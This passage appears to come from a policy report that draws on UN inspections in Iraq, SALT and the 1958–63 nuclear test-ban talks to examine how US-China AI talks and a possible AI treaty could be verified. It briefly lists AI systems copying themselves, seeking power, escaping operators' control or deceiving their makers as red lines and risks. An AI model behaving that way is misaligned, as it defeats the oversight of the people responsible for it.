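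UNSCOM had almost no resources of its own. Governments lent and paid nearly all its staff and supplied most of its equipment, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a retrospective by UNMOVIC, the body that replaced it. UNSCOM could not simply have hired its experts on the open market, because only a few countries had people with practical experience of producing biological or chemical weapons in bulk.

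The inspections in Iraq also needed secret intelligence, because Iraq concealed the full extent of its biological weapons programme until 1995 and destroyed many weapons and documents without letting the inspectors watch. The inspectors had to start investigating instead of just checking Iraq's declarations against what they found. For these investigations they wanted aerial photographs and intercepted messages, which governments could give them.

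This approach worked fairly well as disarmament. A panel chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim (1999) reviewed the results in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*. UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles and had overseen or certified the elimination of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. The panel concluded that most of the banned programmes were gone, though important questions remained, especially about biological weapons.

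On 6 January 1999, The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to learn about Saddam Hussein's security services. One operation, code-named Shake the Tree, used radio scanners to listen to the Iraqis who were hiding weapons from the inspectors. UNSCOM's leaders knew about it. *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, in Arms Control Today, reported that the Clinton administration had confirmed installing listening equipment at UNSCOM's request. The administration gave UNSCOM the intercepts about weapons and kept the rest. According to the newspapers, the information helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 bombing of Iraq.

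*'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that American officials described the information they had kept as a by-product of the search for weapons. The same Iraqi units guarded both the weapons and the president, so anyone listening for news of the weapons would also hear about the president. That defence did not cover a separate operation, which Gellman (1999) revealed on 2 March in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N*.

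UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and inspectors at first drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996 UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas inside that could pick up the microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops, and they placed some stations near important military communication points. The intercepts had little to do with banned weapons, and one inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps.

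According to Gellman's sources, American officials considered that discovery might discredit international arms control, but they judged it unlikely and thought the stakes in Iraq justified the risk. They told neither Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who then led UNSCOM, nor his Australian successor, Richard Butler, though the CIA reportedly informed the American deputy who served under both. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart and would have noticed an extra antenna. Butler reportedly said in private that, if it was true, he and Ekeus had "been played for suckers".

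The reports badly damaged UNSCOM, which was already in trouble. Iraq had stopped inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and the inspectors had left in December, just before the bombing. Russia, France and China had wanted to lift the sanctions on Iraq even before the reports appeared. Iraq had complained for years that the inspectors were spies, and now there was evidence. Diplomats at the UN said the inspection system was less likely to survive (Crossette, 1999, *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*). In February Butler announced that he would not seek another term, and by the end of March Russia had called for UNSCOM to be abolished (Springer, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*).

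### Intelligence in, nothing out

Amorim's panel recommended more intrusive monitoring, but wanted it done by a body with "a clear United Nations identity". In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, or UNMOVIC. Its chairman, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, set out its structure in an organisational plan that the United Nations (2000) published the following April.

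| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Experts on loan from governments, which paid them | Mostly UN employees on fixed-term contracts |
| Money | Donations and frozen Iraqi assets, then a 0.8% share of Iraqi oil sales from 1996 | A share of Iraqi oil sales |
| Equipment | Mostly from governments | Mostly its own |
| Training | Largely on the job | Several weeks before going to Iraq |
| Intelligence | Supplied by governments, some of which also gained information from the inspections | Flowed inwards only |

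UNMOVIC's new staff came under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN employees to seek or take instructions from any government. The commission could still accept intelligence, but only through the chairman or a single office, whose head assessed how useful it was. The plan required the flow of intelligence to be "one-way only". Staff could ask a government to clarify a report or tell it what kind of information would help, but they could not share inspection results in exchange.

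UNMOVIC's independence made it harder to find experts and obtain intelligence. Several countries had sent UNSCOM their best weapons experts, at least in the early years, but UNMOVIC had to recruit and train its own inspectors. It eventually had a reserve of inspectors from more than 50 countries, though specialists such as missile engineers remained scarce. It also had less to offer governments in return for secrets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*, there were allegations during the 2002 and 2003 inspections that governments had not shared all the intelligence the inspectors could have used.

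UNMOVIC's staff had to observe strict confidentiality, so sharing confidential information with their governments would have broken the rules. But the rules could not stop a government from questioning its own citizens when they came home. In January 1999, an American official had insisted that the Americans at UNSCOM, UNMOVIC's predecessor, worked only for UNSCOM, but added that the government debriefed them afterwards.

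Not everyone supported the new structure at first. Russia's UN ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, complained that the plan lacked a political component that would help to avoid conflict with Iraq, as Rice (2000) reported in *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan*. Iraq kept the inspectors out until late 2002, which left them only a few months before the American-led invasion. That was too little time to show whether a UN body with its own staff could have kept the trust of both Iraq and the Security Council. UNMOVIC itself concluded that an inspection agency must both be and appear completely independent.

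### Whether agencies protect their own programmes

Many people would object that security agencies helping to draft a treaty would write it to spare their own programmes. The SALT talks give this objection some support. The Senate committee found that the negotiators had left certain provisions of SALT II imprecise, partly because both countries wanted to preserve flexibility for some of their weapons programmes. Helms had earlier seen each side argue for definitions that covered as many of the other's weapons, and as few of its own, as possible.

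The danger was greater on the Soviet side because nobody outside the military could challenge its claims. Dobrynin recalled that a general might declare that a treaty should prohibit one missile, or count another at a ratio of one to five. The diplomats had no counterargument. In Washington, the Pentagon had to defend its claims on a committee with the State Department, the arms control agency and the CIA, which all had access to much of the same information.

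It also matters which agency gives the advice. The CIA had no missiles to protect, and Helms insisted that his officers be neither for nor against a treaty. His example was the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile that some Americans feared could also shoot down ballistic missiles. If it could, limits on missile defences would need to cover it. Helms expected other departments to read the evidence according to their hopes and fears, and wanted the CIA to report the facts and leave the decision to them. He was praising his own agency, though, and the Senate committee later found that intelligence about possible Soviet violations of SALT I had sometimes been late in reaching the officials who needed it.

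An AI treaty might not allow such a clear separation, because an agency with large data centres could monitor foreign ones while trying to keep its own out of the treaty. Its government would have good reason to take the agency's advice on what it can detect, but much less reason to let the agency decide which facilities to exempt.

Iraq raises a different conflict of interest. The American agencies were tempted by the access that inspections gave them. They had no programme of their own to protect, because the limits applied only to Iraq, and the hidden antennas had no effect on the wording of the Security Council's resolutions. Inspections of foreign data centres would offer similar access. The State Department argued in 1999 that Iraq was unique because other countries accept arms control voluntarily, but a country that can refuse inspectors has even more reason to worry about whom they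 work for.

The usual reply to the objection is that no state ratifies an agreement that its own agencies say they cannot monitor. Excluding the agencies from the drafting would then only delay their objections until the text was finished and harder to change. American politicians said much the same in 1979. The Press (1979), a New Zealand newspaper, quoted one telling television interviewers, "The Senate is not going to buy an unverifiable treaty."

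An intelligence agency's doubts give opponents of a treaty a powerful argument, but they do not amount to a veto. The United States ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 even though the treaty provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly went on making biological weapons. The president signed SALT II even though the United States could monitor some of its provisions only with low confidence. Turner and Brown also drew different conclusions from the loss of the same listening posts.

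The reply is still a good reason to ask the agencies early which limits they could monitor, but it does not justify letting them choose the limits or accepting their answers unchecked. Outsiders can help check those answers, as seismologists did in the talks on a nuclear test ban. In 1979 the Senate committee recommended asking technical experts from outside the intelligence services to invent ways for the Soviet Union to cheat. The experts would receive roughly as much information about American methods as the Soviets probably had, and analysts would use their schemes to work out what warning signs to look for. Negotiators of an AI treaty could try this before signing by asking independent researchers to plan a forbidden training run that the proposed monitoring would miss.

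## The US-China AI talks and the American task force led by the intelligence director

The United States and China have not begun to negotiate an AI treaty, so their security agencies have no treaty text to shape. The two governments first held official talks on AI in 2024, and in September 2026 they agreed on a new dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Treasury and trade officials now lead these talks. American security agencies have a larger role in domestic AI policy. They are setting up secret tests of frontier models, and since October the director of national intelligence has led President Trump's task force on AI.

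### From Geneva to Shenzhen

| Meeting | American lead | Chinese lead | What the governments put in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | National Security Council and State Department | Foreign ministry | Separate summaries |
| Beijing, May 2026 | President Trump | President Xi | A Chinese announcement of a new dialogue |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Treasury secretary | Vice-premier for trade and finance | One line on AI in a Chinese summary |
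| Washington, 24–25 September 2026 | President Trump | President Xi | Parallel statements on the dialogue and the incident channel |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | President Trump | President Xi | A sentence in a Chinese summary on keeping AI under human control |

Published accounts do not place an intelligence or defence agency at any of these meetings, but they do not list everyone who attended either.

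The Chinese foreign ministry sent its department for North America and Oceania to the Geneva talks instead of its arms control department. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, played supporting roles. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American limits on chip exports. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the results modest.

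Brookings and the Asia Society explain the failure of the talks differently. Brookings argues that the discussion drifted into politics and trade because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. The Asia Society thinks both delegations lacked technical expertise. It also thinks the talks lapsed after the change of government in Washington because no agency with real authority over frontier models had a stake in them. Both accounts imply that the choice of delegates limited what the two sides could usefully discuss.

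The most concrete result came six months later in Lima, where Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was not a formal agreement, and, as Brookings points out, neither country made its policy depend on the other's.

Brookings traces the revival of the talks to April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found unknown weaknesses in software and that the company would not release the model publicly. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing the next month. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that they had agreed to start a dialogue between the two governments. The White House made no formal announcement at the time. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that they were hard to agree on while the two countries were competing. The Treasury secretary,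 Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists.

Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York on 20 September. They talked for about eight hours at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). The United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Greer excluded chip export controls, the subject China had most consistently wanted to reopen, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The Chinese summary in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) recorded only that the two sides had discussed AI.

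China accepted the proposal within a week. After the presidents met in Washington, each government published its own account of the result, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The governments created a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The wording does not specify what counts as an incident, how soon a government must report one or who answers at the other end.

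The American and Chinese versions differ on the technology's name and the timing of the next exchange. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese version still calls it AI. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one.

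On 10 November Bessent said that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The presidents met there on 19 November. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, the Chinese summary edited by Xiong (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation.

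Bessent gave a stronger account the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This would go further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese summary does not mention military decisions, so the claim rests on one American official's description of a private conversation. It is also unclear what "major" and "involved" mean.

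Neither account describes a separate session of the new dialogue in Shenzhen, and it is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place in any other form. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither government has announced who will staff the incident channel or when the next AI session will take place.

### Trade officials with a security problem

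Bessent leads the US side because the dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations Trump had already assigned him. The Asia Society notes that the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI policy and that Bessent's small staff will struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want to be involved. He Lifeng is in a similar position, since he oversees finance and trade talks but not the ministries that regulate AI or protect state security.

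Both men have direct access to their presidents, which the diplomats in Geneva lacked. The disadvantage is that a quarrel over trade can easily spread to the talks on AI. The tariff truce and China's suspension of its rare-earth export controls were both due to expire on 10 November, in the middle of the new dialogue's first season. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

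An incident channel also needs facts that trade officials do not have. If an AI system disrupted a power grid, for example, the Treasury could not tell whether a foreign government had ordered the attack, a criminal group had misused a model, or the system had acted without instructions. It would have to ask the security agencies. The agencies would probably decide which incidents the other country hears about, even without a seat at the talks. They would also have reason to say little, because a warning can reveal how an agency learned of the incident.

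Specialists disagree about what the talks should aim for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge suggests a crisis-management mechanism, with red lines on subjects such as AI-enabled hacking and model theft. Brookings, which prefers technical exchanges to arms control, considers both ideas premature. The arrangements so far are closest to what Brookings wants. According to Stanciuc, Bessent presented the incident channel as a means of communication, not as anything like a treaty.

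Any of these aims would require people who understand the models. Triolo thinks both delegations need specialists in cybersecurity, AI and intelligence, as well as people from the laboratories. Because the National Security Agency is a core intelligence organisation, the Asia Society would leave it out of the first rounds, until the scope of the talks is clearer. The agency's staff could help judge a technical proposal, but the Chinese might reasonably suspect them of coming to collect information.

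### What is known of the Chinese agencies

Very little is public about the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The Asia Society describes it as a centre of cyber expertise responsible for intelligence and risks to the state, but no published account shows whether it has attended the AI talks, what it advises the negotiators, or whether it tests models. Slightly more is public about the Ministry of Public Security, which enforces network security rules for companies and is increasingly concerned with weaknesses in AI systems. The armed forces have their own channel for following commercial breakthroughs in AI and reporting them upwards.

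The Cyberspace Administration of China works more openly. It registers generative AI services and requires security assessments from the developers of large language models. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department, so the same agency handles both dangerous models and censorship. A party commission that includes Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, oversees the agency. In July, Brookings reported a rumour that China might send Cai to the first meeting of the new dialogue, but He Lifeng led the delegation to New York.

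A Chinese standards committee and the national computer emergency centre published a second version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2025, under the regulator's guidance. It covers loss of control over AI systems and their misuse for cyberattacks and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it introduces a way to grade risks. American negotiators could start from this document because it is an official list of dangers that they can compare with their own.

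The Asia Society warns that China's formal negotiators may not control the institutions that matter most. The foreign and commerce ministries can take part in talks but cannot direct the military, the security ministries or the economic planners. A Chinese diplomat might therefore know as little about the country's most secret AI work as Soviet diplomats knew about Soviet missiles during the SALT talks.

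### Secret tests of American models

Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up the first American framework for testing frontier models in secret before release. National security agencies develop a classified benchmark with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It measures how well a model can find weaknesses in software, write programs to exploit them, and attack critical infrastructure. The results determine which systems count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to give the agencies up to 30 days of early access to these models, during which the agencies judge whether a model would help attackers more than defenders.

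The order does not create a licence that the government could refuse. The tests also focus on cyberattacks, so they may miss other dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its operators' control. Some companies are uncomfortable with secret evaluations, and some critics fear that even a voluntary review could turn into licensing.

Several agencies are competing for control of the process. The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, had a major part in drafting the order, but the Asia Society considers it weaker than the National Security Agency, which works on both attack and defence. CAISI has the most experience of testing frontier models and has voluntary arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, but it is not a regulator and its position is fragile. In April the White House forced out its new head,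 Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented the order.

The United States keeps its threshold for cyber capabilities secret, which conflicts with Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices with China. A treaty restricting dangerous models would need a threshold that both countries could apply. The United States has a good reason for the secrecy, because a published benchmark could show an adversary what American hackers can do. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it, but American officials tend to hear this as a request for American technology. Anthropic refused to let a Chinese think tank use Mythos.

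A US Department of Energy programme may offer a way around this problem. Since April 2024 the department's nuclear security administration and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top secret environment to see whether they could help someone acquire nuclear weapons. The government and the company then developed classifiers, programs that detect dangerous questions about nuclear technology, and are sharing the method with other developers. Government experts might likewise share a safeguard in talks with China without revealing the secret tests behind it. The Asia Society thinks a technical exchange may be easiest to begin with weapons risks of this kind, since neither government wants such knowledge to spread.

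### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The announcement followed a White House meeting where, according to Trump, AI executives signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. Other members include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story, names these members and gives no deadline for their work.

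Trump wants the task force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI, keep the United States in the lead and protect Americans' interests. Its first work has concerned companies at home, and by mid-October it was concentrating on how to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, according to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026). Gold also found that Clayton had received mostly positive reviews in Washington.

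Clayton's appointment is unusual for an intelligence chief. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the post puts him in charge of broad discussions about domestic technology and economic policy. Richard Helms kept the CIA out of policy during the SALT talks, but Clayton must oversee intelligence on foreign AI while leading an effort to keep American AI ahead. If he later told senators that the United States could not monitor a treaty, they might wonder whether he was reporting a gap in the intelligence or defending the American lead.

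Trump has not publicly given the task force a part in the talks with China, which remain with Bessent. Its members could still influence an agreement. Michael represents the Pentagon's interests in AI, and Clayton oversees the agencies that would have to watch for Chinese violations. The announcement did not name an independent scientist or the head of CAISI as a member.

Trump also said that the task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. It is not publicly known whether the task force has since consulted any religious organisation or public interest group. The promise did not give these groups a seat, a right to see drafts or a date by which the task force must hear them. It also did not connect them with the talks in New York and Shenzhen. Some campaigners' plans include the Vatican as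 a mediator, but it has had no reported part in those talks. Such outreach might make a domestic policy more acceptable to American voters, but it would give a religious organisation no say in an agreement with China.

### The unofficial dialogues

Experts from the two countries kept talking while their governments did not. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Two American participants, Ryan Hass and David Edelman, described it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a UN conference. Former officials and other experts look for policies that both governments might accept, and either government can deny any connection with the results. Edelman, who used to work in government, said that serving officials have no time for 100 hours of discussion or 50-page studies and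 rely on outsiders to do that work.

Hass called the official meeting in Geneva "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. The unofficial talks could help prevent this by showing each side beforehand which topics the other will discuss. According to Hass and Edelman, both countries worry about hackers and terrorists using AI, especially to attack critical infrastructure or make biological weapons. Bessent gave a similar reason for the official talks in May, but he did not necessarily take it from the experts, since the publicity around Mythos had given every government the same worry.

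The dialogue has also covered limits on military AI. Its Chinese participants include Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. An article from the center calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and recommends looking for red lines that both countries could accept. The article says that scholars and retired officers can build a consensus to support later official talks. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons looks like the kind of result such consensus-building was meant to produce, but neither Hass nor Edelman claimed credit for it in the podcast.

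The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together prominent scientists from China and Western countries, who have published joint statements after meetings in England in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. The Beijing statement proposed five red lines. AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers about their ability to do any of these things. The signatories include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua.

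The Chinese government's safety framework of September 2025 covers several of the same dangers as the scientists' statement, but its drafters could have taken them from many other sources. The close working relationship between some experts and Chinese officials is a better reason to think that the officials listen. The Asia Society reports that the foreign ministry depends heavily on outside specialists, including a Tsinghua institute led by Xue Lan, who also chairs a national committee of experts on AI governance. These ties make it harder for outsiders to tell whether such a specialist is giving a personal judgement or the government's position.

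The American side has shown less interest. The Asia Society found in mid-2026 that US officials, including those at CAISI, had not engaged seriously with Chinese AI safety researchers, even at international meetings that both attended. It considers these researchers the most likely source of technical expertise and trust for an official channel, although none of them has authority to negotiate. It also suggested watching whether China would add Zeng Yi, the head of an AI safety institute in Beijing, to its delegation. Published accounts of the New York talks do not mention Zeng.

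## Scientists and the nuclear test ban, 1958 to 1996

In 1958, before their diplomats negotiated a nuclear test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union sent scientists to discuss whether a country could secretly break one. The United States and China have not yet tried this approach with AI. The scientists' answers, some of them wrong, influenced two treaties. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground tests legal, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force.

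### The Conference of Experts

President Eisenhower wanted experts to work out how to monitor a test ban before diplomats negotiated one. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a ban was a political question, but he agreed to expert talks in May 1958. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that the Soviets saw the talks as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans wanted to know whether a treaty was feasible.

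The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August, and governments chose all the participants. The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent a joint Western team, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent separate delegations. Barth explains in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that Washington balanced its three delegates politically. Ernest Lawrence opposed a test ban, Robert Bacher moderately supported one, and the chairman, James Fisk, counted as neutral.

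The US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the American scientists to treat their work as "a purely scientific technical job". Jacobson and Stein (1966), who interviewed many of the participants for *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, found that the delegation had few political instructions. One was that monitoring must cover mainland China. Because the United States did not recognise the Chinese government, the scientists could not name the country and had to ask for a "worldwide" system. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, while the State Department sent only junior advisers.

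The experts agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the air and the oceans, which give off sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. A deep underground explosion may release no debris, so they had to rely on seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. They accepted only one way to tell the two apart, which was the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the ground should first move upwards at every station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground should first move downwards at some stations.

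A small explosion produces a weak signal that soon fades into the background noise, so a network needs more stations to identify smaller explosions. The delegations proposed three networks. The performance given here for the Soviet network is a Western estimate.

| Network | Control posts | What it could identify underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 | 5% of 1-kiloton explosions, 50% at 5 kilotons and 90% at 20 kilotons |
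| American | About 650 | 90% of explosions of 1 kiloton |
| British | 160 to 170 on land, plus about 10 ships | 90% of earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons, but few at 1 kiloton |

A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons. Fisk asked Washington whether the British network would leave an acceptable risk, but he got no answer. On 11 August the scientists accepted the network anyway, which meant making a political decision about how large a secret test the world could tolerate. Diplomats based their negotiations on the scientists' number of posts for the next three years.

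The talks also gave each side a better idea of the other's intentions. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's CIA account of the conference, describes three major political concessions by the Soviets. They accepted 15 to 20 control posts on their territory, foreign observers on some flights to collect air samples, and inspections of suspicious sites. Some Americans had arrived believing the Soviet Union wanted a weak system so that it could cheat. According to Scoville, every Western delegate he discussed this with had dropped that idea by the end.

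Good data sometimes settled an argument. When the Soviets used theory to claim that microphones could detect explosions from very far away, three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 recordings of real tests and showed that the distances were much shorter. The Soviets accepted the correction with only minor changes. No such collection existed for underground tests, so all the calculations depended on one American explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test of September 1957.

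### From earthquakes to inspections

The number of suspicious events in a year is the number of earthquakes at least as strong as the smallest forbidden explosion, multiplied by the share the network cannot identify. The 1958 network would fail to identify about 10% of continental earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. The experts expected this to leave 20 to 100 suspicious events a year, which implies 200 to 1,000 such earthquakes a year.

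Lowering the threshold to 1 kiloton makes a treaty harder to verify, because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones and their weaker signals are harder to identify. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-point drop in magnitude. The experts estimated that about 10,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion, and their network could identify only a small percentage of those on land. Inspectors could not visit thousands of sites, so a treaty covering small explosions would leave most suspicious events unexamined.

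The result therefore depends heavily on the magnitude that an explosion of a given size produces. When American and Soviet scientists met again in late 1959, they derived different formulas from much the same measurements. In both, M is the magnitude and Y the explosive yield in kilotons:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For a 1-kiloton explosion, log Y is zero, so the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. The difference of 0.55 makes the number of comparable earthquakes about three and a half times as large under the American formula. The Americans estimated 25,000 a year and the Soviets 7,400, which they reduced to 3,000 in their final report.

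### New data and the big hole

The 1958 figures were revised in less than five months. In October the United States carried out more underground tests in Nevada, two of which produced enough seismic data to be useful. In January 1959 American diplomats told the Soviets that the network's 90% threshold would be closer to 20 kilotons than to 5. Explosions seemed to produce weaker signals than expected, so more earthquakes resembled them. Stations also needed the first movement of the ground to be three times as strong as the background noise, rather than twice, to read its direction reliably.

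Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told a Senate subcommittee that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions, and that at least 100 of them would be in the Soviet Union and China. Richards and Zavales point out that by the early 1970s seismologists knew the true number for those two countries was about zero.

A second problem arose when Edward Teller, a physicist who had long opposed a test ban, asked colleagues how a country might hide an explosion. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A 300-kiloton bomb could then look like a 1-kiloton one. Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a ban, had told the 1958 conference that an explosion could not be muffled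 this way, but he accepted Latter's argument and helped present it to the Soviets.

The Soviets were outraged, and asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend time and money on ways to evade it. American scientists had found the muffling less effective in practice than Latter's highest figure, and an official panel thought a tenfold reduction was more likely. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* describes the improvements the panel proposed to the network, including about 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10, and unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions. These would have identified most events of 1 kiloton, but would also have put far more equipment on Soviet soil.

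The scientists' meeting of November and December 1959 ended without a joint conclusion. The Soviets rejected the American seismograph because it did not exactly match the 1958 specifications, and left out readings from stations 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, which they considered unreliable. The Americans accused them of distorting the statistics. Barth found that the scientists split entirely by nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a test ban was desirable. He found no evidence that Washington had told its experts to disagree with the Soviets, or that the Soviets did not believe their own arguments. The data were uncertain enough that scientists could honestly reach the conclusion that suited their government.

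### Pugwash and the three inspections

Diplomats began bargaining over how many suspicious events foreigners could inspect in the Soviet Union each year. The United States regarded inspections as the only way to prove that a test had taken place, while the Soviet Union saw them as an opportunity for spying.

| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | About 20 a year | No number |
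| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1962 | 8 to 10 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 to 3 |

The original American figure of about 20 inspections a year was an estimate based on a rule that inspectors would visit 30% of the unidentified events above magnitude 4.75. By August 1962, better earthquake records had reduced the expected number of such events in the Soviet Union to between 10 and 15 a year. Under the same rule, inspectors would have made only three to five visits a year, close to what the Soviets had offered in 1961. But the United States had dropped the magnitude limit so that the treaty would ban small tests too, and the inspections now had to deter those as well.

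A simple calculation shows how much the last few inspections mattered. Suppose that 15 suspicious events happen in a year, one of them a secret test, and that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test. Three inspections would have a 20% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 47% chance. If five of the 15 events were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 74% with three inspections and 98% with seven. Three inspections might therefore have deterred a country from a long series of tests but not from just one. Real inspectors would have done worse because, as Scoville noted, they might have to drill many hundreds of feet to find radioactive proof.

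The Soviet Union returned to accepting two or three inspections partly because of Pugwash, a series of unofficial conferences where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed weapons and disarmament. At its London conference in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, soon known as "black boxes", which would record earthquakes on Soviet territory without foreign staff. The scientists thought an international commission would then need "very few on-site inspections". The Soviet government adopted the idea in December, and in January the Soviet and American governments agreed on three sites in each country, although the Americans wanted at least seven.

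Unofficial contacts also caused a serious misunderstanding. In October 1962 Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, met the Soviet geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, whom he knew from Pugwash. Wiesner said that if the Soviets accepted a small number of inspections, the United States could probably lower its demand. According to Jacobson and Stein, he did not mean as low as three. Khrushchev apparently thought he did, as he later told the American editor Norman Cousins. He persuaded his ministers to offer three inspections. When the Americans still asked for eight to ten, Khrushchev felt betrayed and believed he could not ask his ministers for another concession.

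Wiesner considered five inspections adequate, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, would reportedly have accepted six. But the two sides also disagreed about what to settle first. The Soviets refused to discuss how inspections would work until the Americans accepted their number, while the Americans would not agree to a number until they knew how large an area inspectors could search and who would be on the team. Even an agreement on five might have failed over these details.

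### Why the 1963 treaty allowed underground tests

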